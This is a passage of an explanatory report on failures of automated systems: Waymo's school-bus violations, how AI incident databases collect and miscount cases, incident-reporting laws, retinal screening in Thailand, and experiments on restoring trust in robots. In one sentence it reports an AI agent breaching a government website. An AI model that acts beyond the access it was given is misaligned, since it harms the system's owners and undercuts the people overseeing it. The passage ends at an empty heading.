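Waymo's cars later made an equally obvious error many more times. In the United States, drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

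Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes the defect as one that could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping, so the cars may have noticed the buses. Like the Cruise car, they could respond correctly at first and then move when they should have waited.

Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to establish whether the update had been adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update.

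That shows that the update didn't end the problem, but not that it had no effect. Suppose NHTSA's count covered three months of school before the update and nine months after it. Even if the update had cut violations per month by 60%, more than half of the incidents would still have come after it. Growth in Waymo's fleet would raise that share further. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but a violation can occur without a citation.

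Waymo's robotaxi service has continued despite obvious errors, so one such error is not enough to end a service. The clearest difference from Cruise is severity. Cruise's car had seriously injured someone, whereas Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. However, severity depends partly on luck. A car that passes a school bus may do no harm on 25 occasions and hit a child on the next, so the lack of injuries is weak evidence that the error is minor.

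Disclosure probably mattered too. The DMV accused Cruise of leaving out part of an incident, but NHTSA does not appear to have accused Waymo of this. Waymo also had less opportunity to leave anything out, because the schools recorded violations themselves. In Cruise's case, the clearest evidence was on the company's own cameras, and the DMV first heard about the second movement from another agency.

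Waymo had a longer record for regulators to weigh against the violations. By January 2025 its cars had driven about 57 million miles without a human driver, and its researchers reported far fewer injury crashes than would be expected of human drivers over the same distance. That is useful evidence about ordinary driving, but it doesn't show whether the cars stop for school buses, which are a tiny share of what they encounter.

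The effect of scale is harder to judge. The new inquiry covers nearly three quarters of Waymo's vehicles, so taking them all off the road would disrupt service in many cities. That gives officials a reason to prefer a repair to a shutdown, and it could protect Waymo even if they trusted it no more than they had trusted Cruise. But a larger fleet also encounters more school buses, so it would commit more violations if the software keeps making the same error.

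Cruise and Waymo also faced different authorities. The California agency that suspended Cruise's permits could do so immediately, while Waymo's recorded school bus violations took place in Texas and Georgia. NHTSA is investigating a defect and its repair, and so far has made no finding against the update. Waymo's continued service is therefore weak evidence that regulators trust its cars around school buses.

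## How such failures are recorded and reported

Schools in Austin and Atlanta counted the Waymo cars that illegally passed their buses. Schools with weapons detectors rarely publish any count of errors, so a district considering one has to rely mostly on news reports. Two public databases collect these reports. A district can use them to learn that a product has failed somewhere, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails or whether it would fail at another school.

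### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. Its founders relied on press coverage because AI makers, unlike airlines, had no legal duty to report accidents. According to the database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a research assistant started from a set of links, searched Google for similar stories and read the promising ones from the first three pages of results.

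Anyone can now submit a news article, court filing or other document, which an editor reviews before publication. Several documents about the same event go under one entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask before they create an entry:

1. Was there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system?
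3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did it cause harm, or nearly cause it?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

The editor's third question is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A general risk with no specific event goes into a separate category called "issues."

An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, and Atherton and McGregor's definition of a system can include its human operators and their procedures. When Baltimore County's safety officials cancel a weapons detector's false alert and nobody calls the police, a safeguard within the system has worked as designed, so the event is normally left out of the database. That is sensible for an archive of harm, but it excludes almost all the false alarms needed to calculate how often they occur.

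The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters. Other fields hold the date, the developer, the organisation that used the system, the people harmed and the product. A language model then assigns labels from a standard list of AI risks, according to the website of MIT's own incident tracker.

The database held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). By mid-November 2026 its entry numbers had reached 1828, though the actual count may be slightly lower because editors sometimes merge entries.

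The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and almost fully automatic database. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how it worked in 2025:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI-related terms.
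2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three articles by leading outlets, and adds details such as the country and type of harm.
5. The software compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model decides whether they describe the same event.

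The software collects articles for only four days after an event and writes the summary once, so the first entry never includes what investigators find afterward. It is likely to treat later coverage as a separate event, so one failure can produce several entries.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Many of these entries do not describe a system failure. Recent examples include a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI and a Norwegian plan to restrict data centres.

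The monitor's software also makes errors. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a test of the classifier the OECD used until November 2024. The classifier found 90% of the incidents in a set of examples, and 89% of the examples it flagged were real incidents. But 245 of the 339 examples were incidents, whereas only about one in 100 AI-related news events is an incident or hazard. The 89% may therefore overstate how often a flag is correct in everyday use, as can happen in a bench test of baggage screening where half the bags contain a gun. However, the developers chose harmless examples that resembled incidents, which made the test harder than sorting everyday news. The OECD's description of the newer method gives no error rates.

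### Five entries on three failures

Both databases cover the false alarms at Kenwood High School and Lawton Chiles Middle School. The AI Incident Database also has an entry on Evolv's scanners in Charlotte. A buyer who read only the short summaries would miss an important fact in each:

| Entry | Product named | Harm described | What the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, AI Incident Database | Evolv Express | Unreliable detection and a stabbing | The stabbing happened in Utica, New York |
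| Kenwood, AI Incident Database | Omnilert | Police handcuffed a pupil | Three officials had already cancelled the alert |
| Kenwood, OECD | None | Police handcuffed and searched a pupil | Three officials had already cancelled the alert |
| Lawton Chiles, AI Incident Database | ZeroEyes | Lockdown and police search | A human reviewer had passed the image on |
| Lawton Chiles, OECD | None | Lockdown and alarm among pupils and staff | A human reviewer had passed the image on |

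The AI Incident Database's *Incident 349* lists only the Charlotte district as the user of the scanners, so a reader could easily conclude that the stabbing happened there. The entry is dated 22 March 2022, when a Charlotte principal told staff that the scanners were coming, almost six weeks before they caused chaos at Ardrey Kell. Under the editors' current rules, the stabbing would qualify for a separate entry because it involved a different school district, different victims and a missed weapon rather than false alarms. The entry predates those rules, and the editors don't require anyone to rework old entries.

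The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250*, on Kenwood, has three news articles attached. One of them, *Report 6321*, states that officials had cancelled the alert and that the district had used the software since 2023. Someone who downloads the database to compare incidents by their fields would miss these facts, because they appear only in the article. The incident's description also still gives the Doritos bag as the cause, although Maryland's inspector general concluded in November 2025 that the software had reacted to the pupil's hand.

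The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* links to dozens of articles in several languages, including one headlined "Official: Human error, not AI gun detection system, led to incident". The monitor's note on that article, written by a language model, mentions human error but still calls the software's malfunction pivotal. That description is defensible because there would have been no alert without the software, but a district that wants to avoid a repeat of the Kenwood incident needs to know that a principal missed a cancellation message.

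The OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* wrongly says the software "automatically triggered" the lockdown, when a ZeroEyes employee had looked at the image first. Nobody was injured, so the model's justification for calling the event an incident relied partly on treating the school's safety operations as critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* has only one attached article, from The Washington Post, and the entry's description doesn't mention that the pupil was wearing camouflage.

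The AI Incident Database's automatic labels for Charlotte, Kenwood and Lawton Chiles all attribute the failure to the AI, describe it as unintentional and classify it as a "lack of capability or robustness". A scanner that can't distinguish binders from guns gets the same label as a cancelled alert that reached the police. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three databases, similarly assigns one main failure to each incident, which leaves out the other failures in the chain.

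None of the five entries gives the number of scans or hours of video, the alert threshold or the validated setting. They also omit how guards and principals responded to later alerts and whether the district kept the system. The AI Incident Database lets editors attach a later response, such as suspending a system or retraining staff, but the entries for these three schools have none. In Baltimore County, the district retrained its administrators and kept Omnilert, which would be more useful for a buyer to know than which snack was involved.

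Researchers who use the databases to study what happens after a failure face the same gap. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from three databases. It uses one article per entry, which for the AI Incident Database is the first article linked to the incident. Such an article can report an apology or a call for a review, but it will usually have been published too early to report whether the buyer renewed the contract.

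### Why a count is not a failure rate

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three things that raise the number of recorded incidents: more use of the systems, more harm per use, and more reporting of the harm that occurs. For a school detector, this can be written as:

entries = schools using it × harmful errors per school × share of errors recorded

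Only the middle term describes how well the detector works. Two invented vendors show how misleading the total can be:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 2,000 | 200 |
| False alarms that bring police, per school per year | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Such false alarms per year | 20 | 10 |
| Share that reaches the database | 20% | 10% |
| Entries per year | 4 | 1 |

Suppose vendor A has four times as many entries in an incident database as vendor B, although its detector brings the police to any given school only a fifth as often. Someone who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that vendor A's detector is less reliable. Readers could make the same mistake with the AI Incident Database, where the *ZeroEyes* page lists a single incident and Omnilert has at least two. Without the number of schools and hours of video behind each figure, these counts don't show which product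 is more reliable.

The entries don't use a consistent unit. The Charlotte entry combines weeks of false alarms in one district with a stabbing in another state. Omnilert's false alarm at Parkville High School, in the same district as Kenwood, has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1267*. Atherton and McGregor let editors record a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are similar, or separately if grouping them would hide something useful. Both choices are reasonable for a library of cases, but they mean the totals can't be used as rates.

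A single entry can also represent thousands of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because three entries described whole groups of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of conversations they represented rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither figure shows how much the true number of harmful conversations grew.

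The share of errors that reaches a database is usually unknown, but a rough guess is possible for Baltimore County. Omnilert's reviewers have forwarded thousands of alerts to the district since 2023, and the database has entries for two. If there were 2,000 alerts, one in 1,000 was recorded. The Kenwood false alarm made newspapers around the world because the object was absurd and the police drew their guns. A false alarm that an official dismissed in 30 seconds had neither feature, even if the software's mistake was just as bad.

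The same selection affects other systems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* warns that incident databases favour acute and alarming events over harm that builds up slowly. A sepsis alarm that interrupts nurses 20 times a day does gradual damage, and no single interruption would make the news. Searching a quarter of Spartanburg's pupils every morning is a larger burden than one lockdown, but an incident database is less likely to include it because it doesn't happen on a single date.

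Editors' choices also affect which incidents get recorded. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had found stories about fake election videos there and then searched local news for earlier ones. The search made Kosovo's record more complete, but anyone who compared countries by their totals would conclude that Kosovo had an unusually large problem with AI.

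Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends can be more reliable than totals. If the database always captures 1% of events, a doubling of entries means a doubling of events. But a famous failure can change that percentage. Suppose police respond to 200 false alarms each year, and the share recorded rises from 1% to 2% because reporters have started looking for them. Entries then double from two to four with no change in the detectors. Parkville may be an example, since a school search that found nothing was probably more newsworthy 18 days after Kenwood than it would have been before.

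The OECD notes that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using a share partly corrects for growing interest in AI, but the share can also fall because newspapers write more about AI companies' profits. The amount of AI news is a poor substitute for a measure of use, such as the number of pupils scanned.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the data are so weak that experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. One might ask, for instance, how many of the pupils who pass through a weapons detector at a US school are stopped by police because of a false alarm each school year. The databases give a minimum number of stops, but the number of pupils scanned is mostly private, so nobody outside the companies can calculate a national rate.

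### What companies have to report

Companies rarely volunteer this information. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three databases, removed duplicates and cases without harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents. The organisations that made or used the AI had reported fewer than 2% of them. Laws that compel reports could therefore add a great deal, and three apply to systems like those in the earlier sections:

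| | US crash reports | US medical device reports | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies that make or operate automated vehicles | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| What they must report | Crashes with the driving system in use during the previous 30 seconds, above a threshold of severity | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, malfunctions that could cause either | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights |
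| Usual deadline | Five days for severe crashes, monthly for others | 30 days for manufacturers | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| Publication | Yes, with some details removed | Yes, with some details removed | Not required |

Companies send the crash reports to NHTSA under an order that the agency issued in 2021 and relaxed in 2025. The reports include many minor collisions that no newspaper would cover, so they are far more complete than a news database. But they aren't enough to calculate crash rates, because the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven. Researchers have to get the mileage elsewhere, for example from Waymo's own publications.

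A rule that requires crash reports also misses errors that don't cause a crash. Waymo's cars could pass 25 school buses without triggering a crash report. A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee a complete account either. Cruise, for example, left the dragging out of its first reports.

The medical device rules come closer to covering near misses, because manufacturers must report a malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. They also produce reports faster than a volunteer database. A manufacturer must report such an event within 30 days of learning of it, while Atherton's list of new database entries for mid-2026 includes an AI navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023. But the US Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the manufacturers' reports, warns that they cannot establish how often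 a device fails, because some failures go unreported and information on device use is missing. The duty to report also covers only software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions, so an alarm inside a hospital's records system may not be covered.

The reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems until no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as policing and education, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 relies on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so the proposal would in practice delay the reporting duty too. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU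 law already covers injuries.

School weapons detectors probably fall outside all three regimes. They are neither vehicles nor medical devices, and the EU's list of high-risk uses covers education only for purposes such as admissions, grading and detecting cheating in exams. The rules on biometric systems probably don't apply either, because a detector that looks for guns does not identify people. A detector could still count as high-risk if it were a safety component of certain regulated products, but that would be an unusual way to classify a scanner at a school door.

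Newer laws don't fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. In November, after an AI agent had breached a government website, Australia's prime minister announced an AI regulator that would require rapid reports, according to an entry in the OECD's monitor.

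Some makers of weapons detectors, such as Evolv, are registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and must tell investors about risks that could affect the share price. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk at either time. Disclosure was more common for technical failures, with filings covering the type of risk in 67% of cases.

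The filings are less useful to a school than that figure suggests. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI, and only about 1% of incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident itself. A warning that a company's AI may make errors would count as disclosure, but it wouldn't help a principal decide what to do about binders.

Better disclosure might prevent harm as well as document it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. Those records have a standard form, so people can compare one mine owner's injuries with another's, but no such form exists for weapons detectors.

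### What another buyer would need to know

A useful report would let a school compare its own setting with the one where the system failed. It would need at least these fields:

| Field | What it should contain for a weapons detector |
|---|---|
| Product | Model, software version and alert threshold on the day |
| Validated setting | Who tested it, where, with which people, bags and weapons |
| Place of use | Type of building, what people usually carry, distance from cameras, arrivals per minute |
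| Amount of use | Number of scans or hours of video over a stated period |
| False alarms | Total number, and how many each kind of object caused |
| Misses | Known cases and how staff found them, plus results of tests with hidden weapons |
| Handling of the alert | Who saw it, what each person decided and when, and who called the police |
| Later use | Share of alerts that staff acted on each month, changes to settings or procedures, and whether the buyer kept the system |

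The breakdown by object is worth the extra work because it lets a buyer adjust someone else's results. Epidemiologists make a similar adjustment when they compare death rates in a young town and an old one. If w is the share of people who carry a certain kind of object and r is how often the scanner flags them, then:

false alarm rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 25% of people with a laptop and 2% of everyone else. At a railway station where 5% of people carry laptops, the false alarm rate is 0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 2%, or about 3.2%. At a school where 80% carry them, it is 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 2%, or 20.4%. A school with 1,000 pupils that relied on the station's overall rate would expect 32 false alarms each morning and get 204. Separate rates for people with and without laptops would have let the school predict this before signing a contract.

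The adjustment works only if the scanner responds to laptops the same way in both places, so the report must include the software version and threshold. The adjustment also can't account for objects that nobody carried at the station, but a buyer who saw no binders in the breakdown would at least know to test the scanner on some.

The report should give the number of trials in the hidden-weapon tests as well as the results. A scanner that misses one knife in ten has about a 4% chance of catching all 30 knives in a test, so a perfect score still leaves some doubt.

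The field on later use would record trust, reliance and the buyer's decision separately. If guards searched 95% of flagged pupils in September and 40% in March, they would be relying on the scanner less, even if the district renewed the contract. They might have lost trust in it, or they might have learned to recognise harmless alerts, so the report should include any weapons they found or missed.

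Evolv argues that publishing settings helps smugglers. That justifies keeping some fields off a public website, but not withholding them from other buyers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to aviation, where a well-established confidential system collects reports of near misses. It also recommends that researchers get audit data directly from the organisations that use AI, rather than rely only on public incident databases.

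Much of the information probably exists already. New York's police counted every scan in their subway trial, and Baltimore County's safety office must validate or cancel each alert it receives. Monthly totals of those decisions, with the objects involved, would reveal little to someone planning an attack, but another district could use them to estimate how many alerts its staff would have to check.

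## How trust has been won back

Better records might help buyers avoid a system that has failed elsewhere, but they come too late for staff who have already seen their own system fail. In one of the few studies of its kind, researchers recorded both the early trouble with Google's eye-screening software in Thailand and its accuracy there, but they did not track the nurses' trust over time. The main evidence on how trust recovers comes from experiments in which a robot or decision aid makes a mistake and researchers test ways of making up for it.

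### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness unless doctors catch it early. The 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could identify signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result within ten minutes.

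For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that tried the system. The nurses hoped to learn from its results and to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' readings. "They don't believe us," one nurse said.

The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse poor ones, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. The software gives no answer when it rejects an image, so a rejection is neither a false alarm nor a miss. For the patient, though, it was much like a false alarm, since it meant visiting a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found rejections especially frustrating when they could see no disease in the image. Some spent time retaking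 or editing images to get them accepted.

When a fifth of images fail, more than a fifth of patients can be sent away, because most people have two eyes to photograph. If one failed image is enough to send a patient away and images fail independently, the share of patients affected is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both of a patient's images always fail together, it is 20%. The true share was probably in between, since both photographs come from the same room, camera and nurse.

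Slow internet connections also caused delays because the software had to upload each image. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. Still, Beede told MIT Technology Review that the tool helped when it worked, and that one nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own was "unstoppable" with it.

### Changing the clinic or changing the software

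The researchers could deal with the rejected images by altering the setting or by altering the system:

| Change | What it alters | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist reviews rejected images before anyone refers the patient | Setting | Just as many rejections, but fewer wasted journeys |
| Nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases | Setting | Fewer wasted journeys, but more depends on each nurse's skill |
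| Clinics get better lighting and faster connections | Setting | Fewer rejections and delays |
| Google adapts the model to imperfect images | System | Fewer rejections, perhaps more wrong results |

Google's team made the first change during its research. The second and fourth were only ideas in April 2020. The second would need training, because nurses varied in how well they could read the images. One nurse told Beede's team, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

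A change to the setting helps only where staff maintain it, so another clinic with a bright room and a slow connection would have the same trouble. Baltimore County's retraining of its administrators has this limitation too. A change to the system reaches every user, as Epic's revised sepsis model did, but the maker then has to test the product again because the old results are for a different version.

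Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested Google's software on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. It gave results on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. The researchers compared both with the judgement of a separate panel of specialists, looking for disease severe enough to threaten a patient's sight:

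| | Google's software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Share of patients without such disease correctly cleared | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The software missed about nine in every 100 patients with sight-threatening disease, and the specialists missed about 15. Nearly four in five of the software's positive results were correct, a far higher share than for any of the school detectors. One reason is that severe eye disease is much more common among people with diabetes than guns are among pupils.

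These results don't show that the changes worked. The trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020, at the same time as the fieldwork, so it didn't test the software after the clinics had solved their problems. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but we can't use this figure to judge whether rejections became less common, because it combines patients with disease, patients with poor eyesight and patients whose images the software could not grade. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) pointed out that slow connections and camera trouble still had no validated solutions, and described benefits such as better attendance at follow-up appointments as "implied but unproven".

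The programme continued anyway, and in October 2024 Google announced plans for Perceptra, a Thai medical AI company, to work with the health ministry to bring the software into public hospitals. Medical Device Network noted that Google's partners still had to obtain local approvals. According to *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน* (หวาง, 2025), the two companies aim to support about a million screenings over ten years, free to patients. That averages 100,000 a year in a country where 6 million people have diabetes.

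By November 2026 the ministry was promoting AI retinal screening on a larger scale. It and the drug company Bayer set a target of 4 million people, according to the Thai news site Sanook (2026). The plan suggests that the early trouble did not put the ministry off AI screening, though it may not use Google's software, and 4 million is a target rather than the number of people screened.

Thailand is therefore better evidence that a buyer can keep trusting a technology than that operators regained their trust. The nurses' frustration is well documented, but nobody published a later measurement of whether it passed. Regular checks could at least give staff current evidence on which to base their trust. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the same software after an eye hospital introduced it, using about 1% of the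 photographs.

### What an apology repairs

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured trust before and after an apology. Thirty students at Virginia Tech built a small wall of foam bricks with help from a four-legged robot that had an arm and a screen. The robot fetched bricks in one task and counted the remaining ones in the other. In each task it first succeeded and displayed a happy face, then failed on purpose. It then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at every stage:

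| Stage | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

For fetching, trust fell by 19.5 after the failure and rose by 8.6 after the apology, so 44% of the lost trust returned. For counting, it fell by 20.1 and rose by 7.7, so 38% returned.

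The students mostly regained goodwill toward the robot. In the fetching task, their ratings of its warmth, such as how friendly and supportive it seemed, climbed back to the high 70s. Their ratings of its competence had fallen to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This was sensible, since an apology is little evidence of whether the robot will bring the right brick next time. If a maker programs the same apology into every robot, a bad robot is as likely to give it as a good one, so under Bayes' rule the apology should not change the odds that the robot is bad.

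Every student received the apology, so the experiment can't separate its effect from the effects of time passing or answering the same questions again. A further success seems to have helped at least as much as the apology. Trust rose 9.0 points, from 65.2 at the end of the fetching task to 74.2 after the robot succeeded in the counting task. This comparison is rough because the happy face may have contributed and the researchers say they varied the order of the tasks.

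After one failure, 90% of the students were willing to give the robot another chance, compared with 63% after two. Some of those who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks suggested the robot was not reliable enough for construction work. Students who were already sceptical of robots were also harder to win over with words. Among the five most pessimistic, trust fell further after the first apology. The group is tiny, but several of its members gave the plausible explanation that on a noisy building site they would rather have the problem fixed than hear an apology.

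### Acknowledgement, promises and denial

A robot can also carry on without mentioning its mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) compared this silence with two kinds of acknowledgement. They asked 54 people to solve six picture puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed in the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to close its gripper fully and continued as if it had picked the piece up. Sometimes it then said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and invited the person to make any repairs. Other times it named the fault, apologised, and corrected the mistake if a piece was missing or misplaced.

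Both kinds of acknowledgement led to significantly higher trust than silence after the two failures that left a piece missing or misplaced. The two kinds did not differ significantly, so even a vague admission without a repair seems to have helped, perhaps partly because it told people what to do. After a silent failure, one participant was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". Acknowledging the freeze made no significant difference, perhaps because many people had taken it for a normal pause. So silence is probably most damaging after errors the user has already noticed.

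The study also compared repeated failures with varied ones. Eighteen people saw one kind of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. Varied failures then seemed to reduce trust slightly more than repeated ones. The difference was not significant, although the paper's abstract implies a clear effect. People did rate the robot as less intelligent when its second failure differed from its first, but that gap had disappeared by the third failure.

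This is weak support for the idea that guards will forgive a scanner more readily if it always reacts to binders than if it reacts to binders one day and umbrellas the next. Only six people saw each repeated failure. The researchers had also warned all participants that the robot might make minor errors, which may have softened the effect of every error.

Promises are riskier than apologies. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Karli and others in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. But Nesset and others found that when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if the robot had not responded to its first failure at all. False alarms continue in a new setting, so a vendor that promises to end them will probably break that promise. At the invented school with 20 false alarms a day, guards would still get two a day even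 if the vendor eliminated nine in ten. A promise to cut them to two a day would be easier to keep, and the school could check it.

*Three Strikes and You Are Out!*, a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert, compared apologies, explanations, promises and denials from a robot that made repeated mistakes. None fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials did worst. A denial is especially unconvincing when people can see the error for themselves. It can also create a new reason for distrust, as Cruise found after telling reporters that its car had stopped immediately.

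Corrective action may work better than any of these. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Lane and others in which robots that fixed their own mistakes without asking permission restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. A weapons detector can't correct its mistake this way, because it can't undo a search. Its maker can reduce future false alarms, but guards will notice only over days or weeks. In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for one early failure.

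### Explaining the errors in advance

In 2003 Dzindolet and colleagues published three studies in which students used an automated detector to help them search pictures of terrain for a camouflaged soldier. The students expected the detector to be reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation was that the detector looked for human shapes, which shadows or vegetation sometimes resemble.

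*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as evidence that information about a system's errors helps people avoid both overreliance and disuse. In the original findings, though, people who knew why the detector might err trusted and relied on it more, even when its performance did not justify this. Explaining an error can make it seem excusable even if the system is just as likely to err again.

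It can still be very useful if it helps people distinguish good alerts from bad ones. Suppose that half the pupils at the invented school carry binders, and that the scanner wrongly flags 1.9% of them but only 0.1% of the others. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%. The school has one armed pupil in 200,000 checks, and that pupil is as likely as anyone else to have a binder. With a sensitivity of 95% in both groups, the expected alerts are:

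| | Bag with a binder | Bag without a binder |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| False alarms | about 1,900 | about 100 |
| Real alerts | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Chance that an alert is real | about 1 in 4,000 | about 1 in 210 |

A guard who knows about the binders can tell that an alert for a bag without one is about 19 times as likely to be real. But half of the guns the scanner detects will be in bags with binders. If the explanation leads the guard to wave those bags through, the school will lose half of its real alerts while the staff feel more confident in the machine. It would be better for the guard to have pupils take their binders out and then scan the bags again.

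### Letting people adjust the output

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues tested another remedy for algorithm aversion, which was to let people adjust a model's forecasts. Participants who had to predict students' test scores were told a statistical model's average error and then chose whether to use it. Only about a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but about three quarters did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentile points.

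The amount of control participants had hardly mattered. In another of the experiments, about 70% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points, compared with just under half of those who could not change them at all. This suggests that letting users make small adjustments can overcome disuse of a good model and do little harm, because the forecasts stay close to the model's own.

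The same remedy could be dangerous with a weapons detector, because a small adjustment can have a large effect. Spartanburg's schools used Evolv's scanner one sensitivity setting below the one at which it had detected a Glock pistol. If staff turn the sensitivity down, they will get fewer false alarms and may well trust the scanner more, but it will miss more guns. A safer form of control would let staff add information without changing the sensitivity. For example, they could record what set off each alert so that the maker could improve the software.

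The Thai proposal to let nurses judge borderline images would also give them some control, since they would no longer have to follow a rejection they thought was wrong. Whether it would be safe depends on how many of the nurses' confident judgements are correct, which a clinic could check by having a specialist review a sample.

### Short experiments and long memories

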